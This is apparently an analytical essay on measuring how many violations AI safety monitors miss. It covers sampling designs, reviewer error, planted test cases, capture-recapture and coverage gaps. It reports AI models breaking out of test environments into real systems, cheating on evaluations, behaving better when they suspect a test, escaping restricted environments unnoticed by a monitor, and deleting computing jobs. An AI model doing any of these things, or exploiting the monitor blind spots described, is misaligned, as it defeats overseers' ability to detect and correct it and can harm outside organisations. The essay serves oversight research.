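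Checking equal numbers of outputs from each group worked badly in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers grouped multiple-choice answers by the language model GPT-5.5's stated confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with an equal split, but 2.5 when they checked more answers from the larger groups. GPT-5.5 was highly confident about most of its answers, probably including most of the wrong ones, so an equal split used too many of the 200 checks on small groups that had little effect on overall accuracy.

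If most misses have scores near the threshold, the company should read a much larger share of the high-scoring unflagged transcripts than of the low-scoring ones. If most misses have very low scores, it should sample nearly at random. Since it doesn't know which is true, it could begin with a small sample from every score band and use the results to plan a larger one.

### Grouping by something other than the score

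To measure a blind spot more efficiently, the company needs information that the monitor didn't use or used badly. It could group transcripts by topic, by the tools an agent had access to, or by whether a different model disagrees with the monitor. A bad choice of groups makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as reviewers sample every group at random and the company weights the results correctly.

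Suppose agents had access to passwords in 40,000 of the 888,000 low-scoring transcripts. If reviewers read 2,000 of these and find no violations, there are probably at most 60 misses among the 40,000. If they also read 2,000 of the other 848,000 and find no violations, the limit for that group is still about 1,270. Sampling the first group separately hardly changes the limit on the total, but the company learns a lot about the transcripts where a violation could do the most damage.

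Grouping outputs by length may also be useful. The job-posting study described earlier, *Who Is the Regression About?*, found that its language model missed 55% of remote jobs. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. A monitor could plausibly miss a single harmful command in a long agent session in the same way.

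Disagreement between models is a promising signal, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how much it helps. One AI model checked medical claims written by another. A stronger model then judged 300 of the claims that the checker had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

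| Accepted claims | Number | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second model disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Second model agreed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |

Disputed claims were 12 times as likely to be wrong as claims that both models accepted. But weighting the results by group size implies about 9.5 wrong claims among the 300, and the second model disputed only three of them. Both models had accepted the other two thirds, so a company that read only the disputed transcripts would have missed most of the errors. However, two mistakes among 89 claims are too few to estimate that share well.

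The weighted error rate is 3.2%, whereas dividing the five mistakes by the 100 reviewed claims gives 5%. Masimov and colleagues call the 3.2% a "miss rate", but we call it a false omission rate because it is a share of accepted claims. They estimate from it that about 452 of the claims the checker accepted were wrong. They also confirmed 284 errors among the claims it flagged, so the checker seems to have missed roughly 60% of the errors. That figure is very uncertain, because the 95% range for the number of wrong accepted claims runs from 95 to 963.

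If the company divides transcripts into very fine groups, such as by score, topic, length and tool use all at once, some groups will contain transcripts but no sampled ones. It would have to merge those groups with similar ones before drawing the sample, so that every transcript has a chance of selection.

### Importance sampling and Pinterest's daily measurements

A company can also use importance sampling, which gives each transcript its own chance of selection based on its score, instead of dividing transcripts into groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has used every day for more than a year to estimate what share of users' views went to content that broke a given policy.

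Every item that somebody viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so the chance of selection rises in proportion to both an item's views and its risk score. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. Items without a score, such as new uploads, get a typical score so that they can still be sampled.

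A language model then labels the selected items, and Pinterest uses a version of inverse probability weighting called the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. If p is an item's chance of selection on each draw, then

prevalence = sum of (views / p) for violating items / sum of (views / p) for all sampled items

With Pinterest's settings, views cancel out of each item's contribution, leaving a weight proportional to 1 / (risk score + ε). An item with a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to be sampled as one with the same views and a score of 0.01, but counts for about a fiftieth as much.

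Using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times larger in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues also tested different values of γ in a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval almost three times as wide as at 1, because an occasional violation with a low score then had a very large weight. A tiny chance of selection satisfies the mathematical condition, but it can produce estimates that are usually too low and sometimes far too high.

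When the researchers made the risk score worse in the simulation, the estimate stayed right on average and the interval widened by up to 63%. This is also valuable for a monitor's score, which may become less accurate when the company updates its agent.

Pinterest estimates a base rate, not a miss rate. A company that samples from all its transcripts this way could also record which sampled transcripts the monitor had flagged. It could then estimate recall by dividing the weighted number of flagged violations by the weighted number of all violations in the sample.

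Related work tries to make these samples more robust. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) uses a cheap model to screen database records and an expensive one to label a sample. It builds on an earlier method that sets each record's chance of being sampled in proportion to the square root of its score. This is close to Neyman's rule when scores are accurate probabilities, but they often aren't. Mixing in some uniform sampling gives every record a minimum chance of being sampled, so that the estimate of recall doesn't leave out low-scoring positives.

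In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine both approaches. They divide a classifier's outputs into groups, sample from each group in proportion to its size, and use a score to choose outputs within each group. They don't use Neyman's rule because it requires labels they don't yet have.

They tested the method on six datasets and measured its efficiency, where an efficiency of 2 means the method is as precise as a simple random sample twice as large. On images of handwritten digits, its efficiency with 100 labels was about 9. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), but the combined method reached 1.65. On a second set of digits, however, the combined method was less efficient than importance sampling alone (2.2 compared with 3.4).

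These results suggest that grouping limits the harm from a poor score but does somewhat worse when the score is good. The lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%, about ten times the monitor's false omission rate, so the gains for a monitor could be quite different.

On its alignment research blog, OpenAI has also announced LASER, a sampling method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluations. Methods like this may be very good at finding violations, but a company would also need to know each transcript's chance of selection to estimate how many violations remain.

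### Harmless transcripts that reviewers condemn

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. When violations are this rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate among reviewers can ruin the estimate.

Suppose reviewers recognise every violation but also mistake 0.1% of harmless transcripts for violations. Across the whole unflagged pool, that would add about 1,000 false violations to the 400 real ones. The company would estimate about 1,400 misses and a recall of 30%, half the true figure.

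In the three-band sample, reviewers would wrongly mark about two transcripts in each band as violations, so 62 of their 68 positive verdicts would be right. But each of the two mistakes in the low band would count as 444 misses, and together they would add more to the estimate than all 62 real violations.

A second reviewer can recheck 68 transcripts in a few hours, and should look especially carefully at those with large weights. Similarly, when its estimate suddenly moves, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the positives with the most influence on the estimate to experts. According to Dobi and colleagues, most false positives are borderline content. The company will therefore need a written rule for borderline cases, or the second reviewer may just have a different opinion from the first.

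#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The company could also correct the estimate mathematically. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If r is the share of violations that reviewers recognise and f is the share of harmless transcripts they condemn, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

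true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the measured rate is 0.14%, f is 0.1% and r is 1, so the true rate is about 0.04%, as it should be.

The problem is that the company has to know f extremely accurately:

| Assumed f (true value 0.10%) | Corrected number of misses |
|---:|---:|
| 0.08% | 600 |
| 0.10% | 400 |
| 0.12% | 200 |
| 0.15% | Less than zero |

Estimating f to within a fifth of its value would require about 96 false alarms, which means reviewers would have to read about 96,000 transcripts already known to be harmless. That is more than twice the 45,000 clean transcripts that would show a recall of 90%, so rechecking positives is a much better use of time.

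Pinterest normally leaves the correction off, and turns it on when the false-alarm rate f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the labeller's bias could be mistaken for a real change. For a false omission rate of 0.04%, a tenth is one false alarm per 25,000 harmless transcripts, and few reviewers could keep their rate that low without a second check.

The formula also assumes that r and f are the same in the sample as in the cases used to measure them. If they are measured on clear examples but the sample contains difficult ones, the correction will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a subsample, drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, and measure both rates on it.

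An inaccurate labeller also makes the corrected estimate less precise, because the formula divides every error by r − f. Choi and colleagues calculated when an AI judge with this correction would need fewer human labels than checking random answers directly. Only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model needed fewer on a text benchmark, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking directly. The calculation assumes ideal conditions, so real savings would probably be even smaller.

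### Violations that reviewers miss

Reviewers' failure to spot violations has the opposite effect. If they recognise only 70% of the violations in the sample and don't mistake any harmless outputs for violations, the company will estimate 280 misses instead of 400, and a recall of 68% instead of 60%.

Reviewers may well do worse on the unflagged sample than on the flagged transcripts. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Violations appear in about three of every ten flagged transcripts but only about one in 2,500 unflagged ones, so someone reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts could work for weeks without finding any. Reading transcripts is a different task from searching X-rays, so the effect may not be as large, but boredom and low expectations could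 easily make reviewers miss more violations.

So the company shouldn't measure reviewers' accuracy on flagged transcripts and apply it to unflagged ones. If reviewers recognise 95% of flagged violations, dividing 280 by 0.95 gives 295 misses, which is still far too low.

Reviewers may also do worse if they know that the monitor didn't flag a transcript, since they may trust the monitor or skim. The company can prevent this by putting flagged and unflagged transcripts into one queue in random order and hiding the monitor's scores, flags and any summaries. If it mixed the 2,000 flagged transcripts with the 6,000 from the three bands, about 8% of the queue would be violations, enough to keep reviewers alert. The company could also send some known violations through again to see how often a new reviewer recognises them, although violations that the monitor caught are probably easier to recognise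 than those it missed.

*Who Is the Regression About?* reports suggestive but not conclusive evidence that blinding matters. A person checking whether jobs were remote gave verdicts that tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden.

Hiding information can also remove evidence. In 6% to 12% of postings, removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the clue that the job was remote. A company should therefore hide the monitor's conclusion but leave the transcript intact, and give reviewers the same tools and time for every transcript in the queue.

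### When an AI model labels the sample

If an AI model labels the 240,000 transcripts and people check only the ones it marks as violations, the original problem returns, because the AI labeller is a second monitor and nobody reads what it lets through. A company will still be tempted to do this, since people would take years to read all the transcripts and checking the marked ones removes most of the false alarms.

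A random sample of 240,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about 96 violations. The estimate depends entirely on how many of these the labeller recognises:

| Labeller's recall | Violations people confirm | Estimated misses | Monitor's estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 96 | 400 | 60% |
| 70% | 67 | 280 | 68% |
| 30% | 29 | 120 | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The more violations the labeller misses, the better the monitor looks. The monitor has already missed every violation in this sample, so a labeller that is a similar model with similar instructions will probably miss many of them too, even if it detects violations well in general.

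Many AI labellers may be poor at noticing missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations and pairs of clinical notes, with an error in one note in each pair. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was something added or changed, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact, where 0.5 is chance.

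Rewording the instructions and having the judges vote didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions. Listing the facts in the consultation and checking each one against the note helped, but the best version detected only 37% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. An AI labeller could similarly overlook an agent's failure to mention a failed test. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may find such violations when AI labellers don't.

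People can fix this by also checking a random sample of the labeller's negatives. Suppose the labeller has a recall of 70% and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless transcripts as violations. People read its 1,267 positives, confirm 67 violations, and read 5,000 random negatives. Each confirmed positive counts as about 4.2 misses, and each violation found among the negatives counts as about 199. If they find one violation among the negatives, the estimate rises from 280 misses to about 480. If they find none, which would happen about 55% of the time, the upper limit from the rule of three is still about 600 misses that both the monitor and the labeller failed to recognise.

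The company would get about the same limit of 600 if people read 5,000 random unflagged transcripts without using a labeller. The AI labels can't reduce the number of negatives people have to read to rule out a shared blind spot, but they do make the estimate more precise. For the same amount of human reading, the standard error falls from about 250 misses to about 160, and a better labeller would reduce it further.

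Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method doesn't require the labeller's error rates to stay the same across different kinds of transcript. *Who Is the Regression About?* corrects its AI labels on the same principle. It starts with the labels for the full dataset and adds the average difference that people find in a random audit. The difference can come from any mixture of errors, as long as people read both positives and negatives.

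Pinterest has people review a random subsample of each day's items, including items its language model labelled harmless. The company could likewise have people review a random few hundred of the labeller's negatives each week. That wouldn't be enough to measure a rate of 0.01%, but it could reveal within weeks that the labeller had started to miss a common kind of violation.

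## Planted test cases, second monitors and what AI developers report

A random sample of unflagged transcripts contains so few violations that reviewers spend almost all their time on harmless transcripts. A company can avoid this by using planted cases, which are violations it constructs and puts through its pipeline to see whether the monitor, the later filters and the reviewers catch them. The company already knows the true label of each case, so it can measure recall directly at every stage.

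For example, the company might plant 100 cases. Suppose the monitor flags 60, the second stage keeps 54 of those, and reviewers recognise 51. Recall is then 60% for the monitor, 90% for the second stage, 94% for the reviewers and 51% overall. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's recall runs from about 50% to 70%. To get an equally narrow interval from a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 55,000 unflagged transcripts.

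Planted cases also let us estimate the share of violations the monitor flags, which we can't do from the flagged transcripts alone. Reviewers have confirmed 600 real violations, so if the monitor flags 60% of violations, there are about 600 / 0.60 = 1,000 in total. The monitor would then have missed about 400, or between about 260 and 600 if we use the ends of the confidence interval.

### Whether real violations resemble planted ones

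This estimate assumes that the monitor is as likely to flag a planted violation as a real one. Suppose half of the 1,000 real violations are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor flags all 500 blatant ones but only 100 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 60%. If 90 of the 100 planted cases are blatant, the monitor will flag about 92 of them, and the company will estimate that the monitor missed about 52 real violations instead of 400.

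The company can correct for the wrong mix by estimating each type separately. Reviewers found 500 blatant violations, and the monitor flags 100% of blatant planted cases, so the estimate is 500 / 1.00 = 500. They found 100 subtle ones, and the monitor flags 20% of subtle planted cases, so the estimate is 100 / 0.20 = 500. Together these give the correct total of 1,000.

Ten subtle planted cases are too few for this, though. If the monitor flags two of them, its recall on subtle violations could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, which implies between 180 and 4,000 subtle violations. If it flags 20 of 100 subtle cases, the range narrows to about 340 to 790 violations. The calculation also leaves out any type of violation that nobody thought to plant and the monitor never flags.

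Planted cases can easily be too easy to detect, because the obvious examples to imitate are violations the company already knows about, and the monitor flagged most of those. The company could test for realism by asking people to tell planted cases from real ones, but most of the real ones available for comparison would also be cases the monitor caught.

The choice of planted cases can greatly change the result. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the monitor and tasks the same and varied only how they produced the planted cases, and the measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%. For a company with 600 confirmed violations, those rates would imply from 3 to about 158 misses. The researchers conclude that a company must separately argue that its planted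 cases are informative about real use, and that nobody yet knows how to do so convincingly.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk assessment mentioned earlier, gives results for several kinds of test case. One of its two offline monitors reads only the agent's output (the "completion"), and the other also reads the prompt.

| Test cases | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|
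| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Prompt and completion | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made in a red-teaming exercise | Prompt and completion | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | Prompt and completion | 5 of 7 |
| Stealthy attempts at hidden tasks in a benchmark | Completion only | 96% |
| Synthetic reasoning about high-stakes misconduct | Completion only | 72% |

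The third row is the most interesting because those seven transcripts seem to come from actual use of the model. An earlier version of the same monitor flagged 6 of them and 92% of the synthetic transcripts. The newer version did better on the synthetic transcripts but flagged only 5 of the 7. The difference is only one transcript, and 5 out of 7 is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%, so these results don't show that real violations are harder to catch. But they don't support the assumption that real violations are equally easy to catch, either. Anthropic thinks this monitor's recall is probably high, but that it could be very low if a model knew about certain weaknesses.

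Using real violations as test cases avoids some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and it still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. That seems right, since the cheating people find by hand may also be the easiest for a monitor to find.

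After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran several of its defences on the transcripts. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against hacking would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic analysed in depth, and those in Claude Code's "auto mode" would have blocked two of them. These results are useful for incidents of that kind, but Anthropic tested the defences after it knew what had happened, on transcripts from tests in which it had told the models to break into something.

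### Agents that suspect a test

Some planted cases are finished transcripts that the company adds to its logs. Others come from live tests, in which the company gives an agent a chance to misbehave and sends whatever it does to the monitor. Live tests can produce more natural violations, but the agent may detect that it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test. That figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated or acted on that conclusion.

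There is some evidence that models act on the belief that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses a figure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had one model examine Mythos 5.2's internal state during audits and another score the results. The second model scored 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't say how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

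A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and tried only one such line in one environment.

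An agent that behaves better in tests than in real use looks safer than it is, but this doesn't necessarily bias the monitor's measured recall. If the agent commits 70 violations in 1,000 tests instead of 340, the company has fewer cases to try the monitor on, so its recall estimate is less precise. The estimate is biased only if those 70 are easier or harder to detect than the violations the agent would commit in real use.

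Violations in tests could well differ from those in real use. When Anthropic recreated one of its hacking incidents in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after writing that the environment was simulated. A monitor might accept that statement as an excuse, as in the incident described earlier, and fail to flag the violation. If agents in real use rarely write such things, these tests would make the monitor's recall look too low. But such violations may not be just artefacts of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

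Finished transcripts don't have this problem, because no agent is running that could change its behaviour. But the monitor is often a language model too, and it may react to signs that a transcript is artificial. Griffin and colleagues found such signs in their planted cases, and the signs affected the monitor's verdicts. For example, an agent's reasoning mentioned a "side task" that wasn't in its visible instructions.

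Planted cases also go out of date. In an AISI simulation, researchers told models to try to leave a restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for the models AISI had tested before. The other 55% include attempts that failed for reasons other than being caught, so the 45% isn't the monitor's miss rate. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. Even so, a company that measured its monitor's recall on transcripts from last year's agent could overestimate its recall on this year's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties they examined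 are weakening faster than they had expected.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI concludes in its study of offline monitoring that outsiders can't judge from published figures how well these pipelines work. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a person, so a flag rate of 95% could mean an end-to-end recall anywhere from 0% to 95%.

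This criticism needs a small qualification. In its April assessment, Anthropic says it added the five transcripts from its red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage let four of them through. That stage discards 95% of what it receives from the prompt-and-completion monitor, so keeping four out of five is far better than chance. But a test with five transcripts only narrows the second stage's recall to between about 28% and 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter behind its other monitor, and it regularly changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

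Real incidents suggest that the second stage filters out some cases worth reviewing. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to prioritise other, more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. The pipeline did alert researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions, and to several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.

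Anthropic has also checked some transcripts without relying on a model's score. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings such as training runs, and chose a "substantial minority" of them by random sampling, keyword searches and similar methods. They didn't see many important misses. This is the right kind of check, but the scale was probably too small for researchers to learn much about rare violations. If they had read 200 random transcripts and found no misses, up to 1.5% of transcripts could still have contained one.

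OpenAI also uses planted cases, according to GovAI, and reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. In the example with 500 blatant and 500 subtle violations, employees might report 40, all blatant. The monitor would have flagged all 40, which would suggest a recall of at least 93%, even though it missed 400 of the 1,000 violations.

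GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of planted attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make planted attacks similar to the real attacks they are worried about.

Multiplying the second figure by the third gives end-to-end recall on planted cases, and the first shows how much traffic that recall applies to. The fifth is the hardest to follow and to verify, because nobody has a collection of the real attacks that monitors missed. Companies could at least publish a few planted transcripts of each type so outsiders can judge how obvious they are.

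### Estimating the total from two monitors

Employee reports would be more informative if they helped to estimate how many violations neither the employees nor the monitor found. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem, estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch has marks. The same method can be applied to two monitors that read the same transcripts.

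Suppose reviewers confirm 600 violations among monitor A's flags and 500 among monitor B's, and 400 violations are in both groups. Monitor A caught 400 of the 500 violations that B found, or 80%. If B's 500 are typical of all violations, A's recall is also 80%, and the total is 600 / 0.80 = 750. In general,

estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both

The two monitors found 700 different violations between them, so the company would conclude that only about 50 remain.

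If the true total is 1,000, however, 300 remain. Monitors that made their mistakes independently would have had about 0.60 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 300 violations in common, but these had 400. The extra overlap makes A look better than it is, because B's 500 violations included too many that were easy for A. Differences in difficulty can produce exactly these numbers:

| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
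| All violations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by A | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Found by B | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Found by both | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If reviewers can tell blatant violations from subtle ones, the company can fix this by applying the formula to each type separately. The formula then gives 500 × 375 / 375 = 500 blatant violations and 100 × 125 / 25 = 500 subtle ones, both of which are correct.

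A complete blind spot can produce the same totals. Suppose neither monitor can recognise 250 of the violations, and they err independently on the other 750, with A finding 80% and B two thirds. They would again find 600 and 500, with 400 in common. The 250 could not be detected by dividing up the violations they found, whatever grouping was used.

The usual confidence interval does not reflect either problem. For these counts it runs from about 730 to 770, because it accounts for chance but not for shared mistakes. More data would narrow the interval around the same wrong number.

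Monitors can also overlap too little. If the company instructs B to look for what A tends to miss, the two might have only 100 violations in common, and the formula would give a total of 3,000. When the company has good reason to think the monitors share blind spots, it can treat 750 as a rough minimum for the total, and therefore 80% as a maximum for A's recall.

#### Why the second detector is rarely independent

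Two AI monitors probably share many blind spots, for the same reasons that an AI labeller tends to miss what the monitor missed.

Sometimes two monitors' findings overlap because of how the company chose what each one reads. In April, both of Anthropic's offline monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt-and-completion monitor automatically read everything the completion-only monitor had flagged, but only a sample of the rest, so it would find many of the same violations even if the two monitors made unrelated mistakes. To use capture-recapture, Anthropic would have to count only the traffic it chose for the prompt-and-completion monitor without regard to the completion-only monitor's flags.

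Employee reports have different weaknesses but still overlap with what the monitor catches. Employees tend to notice violations with visible effects, such as deleted files, and these often involve commands that a monitor can easily recognise. Employees may also look for violations because they have heard that the monitor flagged something. If engineers adjust the monitor after each report until it catches that kind of violation, it will do better on reported violations than on unreported ones.

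A more independent detector would use different evidence. Anthropic mentions security systems that watch its computers and people who later review code that an agent wrote. A network log, for instance, records an agent's connections regardless of what the agent wrote about them. Such a detector doesn't need high recall. If it finds 50 violations for reasons unrelated to how suspicious the transcript looks, and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, the monitor's recall is about 60%, with a range of roughly 45% to 74%. This estimate depends on the reasons being unrelated, which only choosing transcripts at random can guarantee.

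### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched for the same kind of incident more than once in the summer of 2026, so its first search can be checked against later ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic started to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents by the next day.

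Anthropic had used an AI agent to gather those transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the overlooked set. Anthropic widened the search only after finding this incident. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for closer review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

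The first search therefore found at most three quarters of the severe incidents. The fourth incident was not among the 141,006 runs it covered, so neither judging the transcripts better nor checking a random sample of those runs could have revealed it. As a result, Anthropic told the public in July that the earliest incidents dated from April, but the fourth had happened in January, about seven months before anyone found it.

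The wider search's recall is harder to estimate. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging because they work like planted cases that nobody had to invent. But four successes out of four are compatible with a recall as low as 47%, even if the four are typical of all severe incidents. Capture-recapture gives a more favourable estimate. The first search found three incidents and the wider one found four, with three in common, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent, but the same company ran both, used Claude in both and looked for the same signs.

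All four incidents also involved internet access, which the first scan looked for, so they provide little evidence about severe misconduct that left no signs of internet access. Such misconduct could be among the 472 million transcripts that Claude didn't review. If there were one case per 100 million transcripts, about five would remain, and an affordable random sample would probably miss them all.

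The incidents are also evidence against relying on victims to report serious violations. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Violations that no monitor read

A monitor can miss a violation by giving it a low score or by never reading it. A better monitor would help only with the first problem. Anthropic's April assessment says that the company's offline monitoring did not cover training runs or most evaluations. The four hacking incidents all happened in evaluations, so they are probably better evidence about gaps in coverage than about the monitors' recall.

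Coverage also varies greatly within the traffic that Anthropic does monitor. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists these rates, which match the ones Anthropic gave in April:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---:|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Completion only | 100% |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
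| Consequential actions in common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02% |

Some of these shares understate how much the monitors cover. An agent session often contains many exchanges. If each exchange has a 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one in a session of ten. At a 0.2% chance per exchange, that falls to 2%. Roughly half of the text from common agent software reaches the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point.

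Researchers read about 50 agent sessions each week. That number depends on how much time they have and how strictly the filters select sessions, so it can't show how many violations occur. Violations could double while researchers still read 50 sessions a week.

A monitor that reads only a random sample of exchanges misses most violations, but the company can still estimate how many there are. Suppose the monitor reads a random 0.2% of 10 million exchanges, and reviewers confirm three violations among its flags. Each represents 500, so the monitor would have caught about 1,500 if it had read everything, with a range of roughly 300 to 4,400. To estimate the total, the company would still have to add the violations that the monitor reads but doesn't recognise.

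No such estimate is possible for traffic that had no chance of selection. The clearest case is the contractor conversations mentioned earlier, some 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 people. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the recording of flags. For eleven months, nothing that the filters would have flagged reached a reviewer. The platform's flag records would have been empty whether or not any contractor had misused it.

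Anthropic could search this traffic later only because it had kept the raw transcripts. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low". It adds that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Other gaps lie outside a company's own records. AISI was running Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real targets during a test in July 2026, and Anthropic had still not reviewed the transcripts by mid-August.

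Planted cases are very good at finding gaps in coverage, and they don't have to resemble real violations to do this. Each week, the company can send a violation so blatant that the monitor should always flag it through every product, contractor platform and internal tool, and check that it reaches the review queue. A missing flag would almost certainly mean that the monitor isn't reading that traffic or that the flag got lost. If Anthropic had sent one such request through its contractors' platform in May 2025, it could have discovered the problem within days instead of eleven months.
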